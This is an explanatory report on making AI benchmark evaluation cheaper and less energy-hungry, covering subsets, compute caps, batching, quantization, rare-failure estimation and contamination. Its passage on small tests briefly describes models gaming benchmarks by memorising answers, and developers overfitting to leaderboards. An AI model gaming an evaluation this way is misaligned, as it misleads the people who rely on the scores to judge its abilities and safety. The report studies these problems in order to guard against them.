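Researchers have cut question sets by a factor of 100 or more, compared with about 2 to 7 for most agent benchmarks, mainly because question sets start out far larger. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) lists ten agent benchmarks with between 45 and 607 tasks. A random sample of 100 items has a standard error of about 5 points at a score of 50%, however large the full set is.

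| Benchmark | Items | Cut if 100 items are enough |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,000 | 140-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5-fold |
| OSWorld | 295 | 3-fold |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | None |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | None |

Even the full CORE-Bench Hard has a standard error of 7.5 points at that score, so it has no precision to spare.

Success on one agent task is also a weak predictor of success on another. In Ndzomga's data, the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks from the same benchmark ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. Scaffolds add another difficulty, because a subset of tasks has to work for new scaffolds as well as new models.

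A smaller percentage cut can save more electricity than a larger one if the full benchmark uses more to begin with. At 0.83 kilowatt-hours per task, running an agent on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take about 415 kilowatt-hours, and removing 58% of the tasks would save about 240. A full run of MMLU with 500-token answers takes about 4.7 kilowatt-hours, so even a 99% cut saves less than 5. If running the agent's tasks side by side made each one 30 times more efficient, the 58% cut would still save more, at about 8 kilowatt-hours.

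Ling and colleagues describe a more drastic approach, which is to skip the agent benchmark and predict its result from tests that use less compute. This could save nearly all the energy, but the predicted results have the same weaknesses as other predicted scores.

### Spending less on each task

An evaluator who can't drop many tasks can try to make each one shorter, sometimes apparently without affecting the score. Aggarwal and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra issue several mouse and keyboard actions at once instead of waiting for a new screenshot after each one. Its score on OSWorld stayed at 91.6%, and the average time per task fell from 183 seconds to 127.

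Other savings change what the benchmark measures. PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate research papers, has a version called Code-Dev in which the agent writes the code but nobody runs it. This halves the cost of the agent's attempts to about $4,000 and cuts the cost of grading from $66 to $10 per paper. It also skips the experiments, which take up to 12 hours per paper on an A10 GPU. But code can look complete to a judge and still crash or give the wrong result, so a high score on Code-Dev doesn't show that the agent can replicate a paper.

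The simplest method is to cap tokens, steps, time or money. ResearchGym, which tests agents on machine-learning research, allows $10 of model usage and 12 to 24 hours on one GPU. A cap makes the maximum cost predictable and stops agents that are stuck in a loop, but it also stops agents that are making slow progress.

### What a low cap can hide

A tight budget understates a model's ability more on some benchmarks than on others. On OSWorld, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both low and medium reasoning effort, though the medium setting took twice as long. On OSWorld 2.0, moving from low to medium raised its score from 35% to 60%. An evaluator who chose the low setting because of the OSWorld results would have badly underestimated the model's ability on harder tasks.

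McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that an agent's score may level off because the test limits turns or time, even if the agent could do better. They add that differences between leading models often become clearer when the models can use more compute. In a passage quoted by METR, they write that newer models improve mainly by completing more tasks and doing so more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens. A low cap on compute can therefore hide much of the progress from one model to the next.

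METR also quotes the UK AI Security Institute, which capped its agents at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the agents succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate their time horizon, a measure of how long a task an agent can handle. The cap kept the test useful for comparing models, but the capped results understated the agents' full ability.

This matters most in safety testing, where the question is often whether a model can do something dangerous at all. An evaluator who stops at $10 per task learns only what the model can do for $10, but a determined attacker may spend far more. METR cites AlphaCode, an early programming system whose success rate rose from close to zero on the first try to over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million. Saving some electricity is a weak reason for a low cap when wrongly concluding that a model is safe could have serious consequences.

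Evaluators may be able to keep some of the saving by giving a large budget to only a sample of the tasks. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks within 1 million tokens each. Continuing the other 60 to 10 million tokens each could take another 540 million. Continuing only 15 of the 60, chosen at random, would take at most 135 million. If the agent solves 5 of the 15, it would probably have solved about 20 of the 60, so its estimated score is 60% instead of 40%. The standard error from sampling is about 6 points, which is too large to compare agents with similar scores but small enough to show that the cap lowered the score. The evaluator has to save each unfinished rollout to resume it later, and shouldn't tell the agent at the start that it has only 1 million tokens, because that could change how it works.

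## What cheaper evaluation can miss

A token cap lowers an agent's score, which is easy to see by comparing capped and uncapped runs. Other savings can leave the average score almost unchanged while changing the results for particular groups or hiding rare failures. The Vector Institute compared several money- and energy-saving methods on the same models and measured the energy each one used.

### Batching and quantization

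Batching saves energy because each time the GPU fetches the model's weights from memory, it can use them for every item in the batch. A batch of 32 produces 32 tokens per fetch, instead of the one produced when items are run singly.

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 models on recent Nvidia GPUs and found that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Memory limits batch size, because the GPU has to store intermediate results for every item in progress. When Qwen 3 32B reasoned through problems at length, at most 128 answers fitted in memory, compared with 512 in ordinary chat, and each token took about twice as much energy. Reasoning benchmarks can therefore use more energy per token as well as more tokens. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) points out that batching can also waste work on padding, the filler that some software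 adds to make all prompts in a batch the same length.

Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits. Developers usually release models in a 16-bit format called BF16, so seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes. They take up 7 gigabytes with 8 bits and 3.5 with 4 bits. In the simplest version, which *Towards Green AI* describes, the software divides each weight by a scale factor and rounds the result to a whole number:

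**Stored number = round(weight ÷ scale)**

Suppose the weights run from −0.8 to 0.8. With 8 bits, the stored numbers run from −127 to 127, the scale is 0.0063, and a weight of 0.300 is reconstructed as 0.302. With 4 bits, they run from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.114, and the same weight is reconstructed as 0.343. Real methods reduce this error by giving each small block of weights its own scale.

Smaller weights take less energy to fetch, but the GPU also has to convert numbers between formats as it works, and this can use more energy than the smaller weights save.

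### Seven ways to run the same test

*Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* tested three models on 2,000 text questions from BBQ and 1,998 questions about images from a related benchmark, BBQ-V. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-30B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. All tests ran on one A100 GPU.

The reference condition was the full benchmark with 16-bit weights, run one item at a time. The other six conditions were larger batches, 8-bit weights, 4-bit weights, fewer items (from 75% down to about 12.5%), half the items with larger batches, and half the items with 8-bit weights. The researchers measured accuracy and had GPT-5.4 mini rate the reasoning in each answer for bias and quality, without seeing the correct answer. The energy figures cover the GPU during question answering but exclude GPT-5.4 mini's ratings.

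The table gives the range across the six combinations of model and benchmark.

| Change from the reference | Energy (reference = 1) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | 0.22 to 1.15 | −0.35 to +0.25 |
| 8-bit weights | 1.79 to 4.26 | −0.75 to +0.40 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.83 to 1.14 | −7.05 to +1.10 |
| Half the items | 0.50 to 0.52 | −0.32 to +1.28 |
| Half the items, larger batches | 0.12 to 0.58 | −1.13 to +0.70 |

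Dropping items gave the most predictable energy saving. Energy use fell almost exactly in proportion to the number of items (R² = 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the smallest subsets used 12% to 13% of the reference energy. The subsets kept the balance between categories, which probably helped keep the average answer length steady. Energy use might not track the number of items as closely in a subset chosen for its difficulty.

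Larger batches saved energy in five of the six combinations, by up to 78%. These savings are relative to processing one item at a time, which is wasteful, so evaluators who already use batches would save less.

Using 8-bit weights increased energy use every time. Even with half the benchmark items removed, runs with 8-bit weights used 0.93 to 2.12 times the reference energy, a saving of at most 7%.

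### When running time misleads

Energy is average power multiplied by time, so running time is a good guide to energy use only if power stays about the same. With larger batches, Qwen2.5 finished the image questions in 56 minutes instead of 73, but the GPU's average power rose from about 230 watts to 344, so energy use rose by 15%. Padding may be the reason, though the study doesn't establish a cause.

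With 8-bit weights, by contrast, Qwen2.5 drew about half as much power as before on the text questions, but it took 8.2 times as long and so used 4.3 times the energy. *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) reports a milder increase in energy use on a small device. Storing Llama 3 8B with 8 bits cut its power draw by up to 44%, but the 16-bit version used about 23% less energy to finish the same job.

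In *Towards Green AI*, by contrast, energy closely tracked running time across ten quantization methods, and Luo and colleagues found the same with agents. Running time is probably a good enough proxy for energy when an evaluator drops items and changes nothing else. If the change affects how hard the GPU works, the evaluator should measure energy directly.

Despite the Vector Institute's result, 8-bit weights can sometimes save energy. The same software library, bitsandbytes, was among the most efficient options in *Towards Green AI*, although that paper compared it with 32-bit weights, which take twice as much memory as 16-bit ones. In *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026), which also used A100s, an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter model used 42% less GPU energy than the 16-bit version. That test used vLLM, a program designed to serve many requests at once.

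Batch size probably explains much of the disagreement. Chung and colleagues compared 16-bit models with versions in FP8, another 8-bit format:

| Batch size | Comparisons in which FP8 used less energy | Median change in energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

The Vector Institute ran its 8-bit models one item at a time, which is close to the worst case. An evaluator can test a particular set-up by running a hundred items both ways and comparing the energy counter readings.

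### Where the 4-bit models went wrong

The 4-bit weights lowered accuracy in five of six combinations, but the overall figures don't show where the errors were. Half of the BBQ questions are ambiguous, meaning they omit the information needed to single anyone out, so the right answer is that there is no way to know. The other half include that information.

| Model | Change on ambiguous questions | Change on clear questions |
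|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −9.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | −7.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | +0.3 points | −14.4 points |

The two Qwen models more often singled someone out without evidence, which is what a bias test is meant to detect. Gemma more often missed an answer that the text supported. Its overall accuracy fell by 7 points, but its bias score on BBQ improved from 2.84 to 2.24 (lower is better), so someone who read only the bias score would have concluded that 4-bit Gemma was the better model.

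A more basic problem is that quantizing a model to save energy on a test changes the model. Testing the 4-bit version makes sense if a company plans to release that version, but if the release will be 16-bit, the results are for a different model from the one people will use.

### How much depends on which items stay

The researchers drew five subsets at each of two sizes, half the benchmark and the smallest size, and compared how much the results varied between subsets. Results varied more between the smallest subsets in all 18 comparisons, which covered three models, two benchmarks and three measures (accuracy, how often bias appeared, and reasoning quality).

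Sampling theory predicts that accuracy will vary more between smaller subsets, so the size of the effect is more informative. For Qwen3 on the image questions, the standard deviation of accuracy between subsets was 0.8 points at half size and 2.9 points at the smallest size. With the smallest subsets, the choice of questions alone could easily produce an apparent 3-point improvement.

Subsets can also agree with one another and still be wrong. Gemma averaged 93.1% on the five half-size BBQ subsets, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but it scored 91.8% on the full benchmark. The subsets overlapped heavily, so they shared most of their error. Someone comparing only the subsets would have estimated an error of about 0.1 points, when the actual error was 1.3 points.

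The study covers three fairly small models, two bias benchmarks, one type of GPU, one quantization library and one judge. The researchers also didn't decide beforehand how large a change would matter. Their results show which methods changed the scores most in this set-up, but not whether any of the methods would be safe to use elsewhere.

### Subjects and languages

Testing a model on fewer items can hide a weakness. Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 items, 40 of which test one skill. If a new version of the model does 30 points worse on that skill, its overall score falls by only 0.6 points. A random 10% subset would contain about four of the 40 items, so the score for that skill would have a standard error of up to 25 points.

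*Beyond Scores and Rankings* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss on eight multilingual benchmarks, each with results from about 40 models. It groups items by the ability they test, pooling all the languages, and checks whether a subset of items identifies each model's three weakest groups. The table shows the results for subsets containing 10% of the items.

| Method | Rank correlation with the full benchmark | Share of the three weakest groups found |
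|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.94 | 41% |
| Random sample, stratified by group | 0.93 | 57% |
| tinyBenchmarks | 0.96 | 63% |
| DiagAnchor | 0.94 | 72% |

The random sample looks excellent by the usual standard of ranking models, but a developer who used it to decide what training data to collect would miss more than half of the weakest areas.

Liu and colleagues propose DiagAnchor, a method that gives each group at least one item where possible and divides the rest in proportion to the square root of group size. A group of 400 items therefore gets roughly four times as many as a group of 25, instead of 16 times as many. Within each group, the method picks items that represent different patterns of success among the source models. It then predicts the target model's results on the untested items and corrects those predictions using the model's actual answers.

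The method estimated the overall score less accurately than the random sample did, with an average error of 1.7 points compared with 1.3. It still missed more than a quarter of the weakest groups, and it relies on software that labelled only 80% to 88% of items correctly in tests. Some groups are so small that even the full benchmark can't reliably show whether the model is weak there.

Different scores from the same benchmark can also rank models differently. On a driving benchmark with four scores, Lin and colleagues found that only one of the six possible pairs produced closely matching rankings. A subset of a benchmark that reproduces the main score may therefore still distort the others.

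### Rare failures

Suppose a model answers 100 harmful requests and refuses all of them. If it fails with probability p on each request, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is approximately:

**Upper bound on the failure rate = 3/n**

If a model has no failures in n test requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 100 requests the bound is 3%, so the test can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. A model with that failure rate would pass the test 37% of the time.

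The next table shows how many tries are needed if none fails. The energy figures use the hypothetical set-up from the cost identity.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tries | Energy, 500-token answers | Energy, 10,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.1 kWh | 2 kWh |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 kWh | 20 kWh |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 kWh | 200 kWh |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 kWh | 2,000 kWh |

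A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. As with average scores, repeat runs of the same items can't replace new items.

Methods for shrinking benchmarks don't remove this limit. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports that adaptive testing can approximate the ranking of models on one safety benchmark with 99.7% fewer items. A ranking helps identify the safer model, but it doesn't show that the safest model is safe enough. At a million requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means ten failures daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that behaviour too unlikely to turn up in testing can appear regularly once the public uses a model.

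Measuring a rare failure takes even more tries than ruling it out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million tries. At 500 tokens each, those tries would use about 3,300 kilowatt-hours.

They found a way to reduce this number for some tasks, because failures tend to cluster. They took school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of failures by the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their method identifies which values cause trouble, tests those more often, and then corrects for the extra testing.

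For example, suppose 2/7 normally appears in 10% of the versions, and the method raises this to 80%. Each failure with 2/7 then counts as 0.1/0.8, or one eighth. If 1,000 tries produce 40 such failures and no others, the estimated failure rate is 40 × ⅛ ÷ 1,000 = 0.5%. Ordinary sampling would produce about five failures in 1,000 tries, which is too few for a precise estimate.

The method needed up to 156 times fewer tries than ordinary sampling, but that figure comes from one model on one problem, where a majority vote of 16 attempts decided the final answer. With a vote of four, the gain for the same model and problem almost disappeared. Most gains were between 1-fold and 20-fold. The method also needs a problem whose parts can vary systematically, and it helps little if failures are scattered. Even so, it showed that two models with over 99.9% accuracy on the same problem had failure rates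 that differed by a factor of 2.4.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a different shortcut for safety-trained models. The method moves a model partway back towards its behaviour before safety training, so that failures become common enough to measure, then extrapolates to the failure rate of the unmodified model. With about 1,000 labelled answers and a cheaper scan of unlabelled ones, it can estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. This is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, but not to compare two similar models.

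Current models still fail on easy questions often enough that testing each question only once can miss differences in reliability. On *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort got 97.8% right on a single try, but only 92.4% of question families right when every variant and every repeat had to be correct. At low effort, the figures were 94.9% and 74.3%. A short test with one try per question would show a gap of about 3 points between the two settings, compared with about 18 points on the stricter measure.

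### Small tests are easier to game

If a model has memorised 50 answers it would otherwise get wrong, its score rises by less than half a percentage point on a 14,000-item benchmark, but by 50 points on a fixed 100-item subset that contains all 50.

A small test can also mislead developers even if they never see the answers. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 50%, and keeps the one that scores best. If the chance errors are independent, the winner's score will be about 9 points too high on a 100-item test and about 2 points too high on a 2,000-item test. Versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but it is still larger on shorter tests.

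The problem gets worse with repeated use. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved how large a test set must be to identify the best score reliably when developers respond to earlier results. The required size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions if the leaderboard has a single score, but it can grow with the square root if there are enough separate scores. Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

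Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real benchmark collections by submitting up to 32,768 random combinations of existing models and learning from the leaderboard's responses. When the leaderboard showed scores for separate tasks, the attack produced a false winner, an entry that ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones, in 95% of trials. When it showed only new records in the overall score, the attack succeeded in 49% of trials. However, they also cite an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle data-science competitions that found little serious overfitting from ordinary use, and they leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development.

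Whoever chooses the subset can also bias the result. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared algorithms for training control systems on 57 datasets. Subsets of 10 datasets gave a different winner from the full set about 25% of the time, and subsets of 25 did so about 10% of the time. A developer could therefore search for a plausible subset on which its own method wins. Choosing the subset at random with a published seed, before anyone sees results, prevents this.

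Changing the questions in a subset regularly makes it harder to train a model towards them. An evaluator could draw 400 of MMLU's 14,000 questions each month and go almost three years without repeating one. Scores from different months aren't directly comparable, so the evaluator should also run one or two reference models on each new draw.

Rotation doesn't help if models have already seen the whole pool. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, warns that nobody can undo this kind of contamination and that the risk grows as a benchmark ages. When researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems matched to the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, some model families scored up to 13% lower on it, according to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*. The remedy is to refresh the items or keep them private:

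- LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and similar benchmarks add new questions regularly, some of them weekly or monthly, as *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) describes. New questions aren't automatically safe, though. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cautions that a recent publication date doesn't prove that a test set is clean.
- M-GATE keeps its items private and publishes only scores and a few examples. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) objects that private testing depends on a trusted third party and creates bottlenecks.

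Ling and colleagues suggest that developers of new benchmarks release a compact set from the start. This would save energy for everyone who uses the benchmark, but a smaller set would also be easier for models to memorise. Developers could get most of the benefit by publishing the compact set and holding back the remaining items for later rounds of evaluation.

### Checks before a reduced test supports a claim

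No percentage of items is safe for every benchmark, as both Ling and colleagues and the Vector Institute researchers stress. Whether a reduced test is good enough depends on the claim, so the evaluator should write the claim down first, along with the largest error that would be acceptable. The remaining checks follow from the failures above:

1. Fix the items in advance and give the subset a version number, so that others can run the same test.
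2. Keep the prompts, judge, scaffold and model settings the same as in the full benchmark. If one of them has to change, test that change separately.
3. Compare the subset with the full benchmark on models that played no part in choosing it. Include a stronger model than the ones used to build it, since score predictions often fail there.
4. Repeat the comparison for every group, language and measure that the claim mentions.
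5. Work out the smallest difference or failure rate that the test can detect, and call anything smaller unresolved.
6. Measure the energy of both versions, including the judge.
7. Decide when to replace items and when to run the full benchmark again.

The third check requires some full runs, so it makes sense mainly for a subset that people will use many times.

| Use | Is a reduced test adequate? |
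|---|---|
| Following a model during training | Usually, with an occasional full run |
| Screening many models | Yes, if the close contenders go on to a longer test |
| Ranking models that differ clearly | Yes, if the evaluator reports close pairs as ties |
| Choosing between two similar models | Often not; it may take nearly all the items |
| Finding weak subjects or languages | Only with enough items in each group |
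| Showing that a failure is rare | Only if the number of tries satisfies the 3/n rule |
| Publishing a score to compare with earlier full results | No |

Safety decisions need the strictest standard. Liu and colleagues advise against using a subset in place of full or human evaluation when the stakes are high, even though their own method is designed to make subsets more informative.
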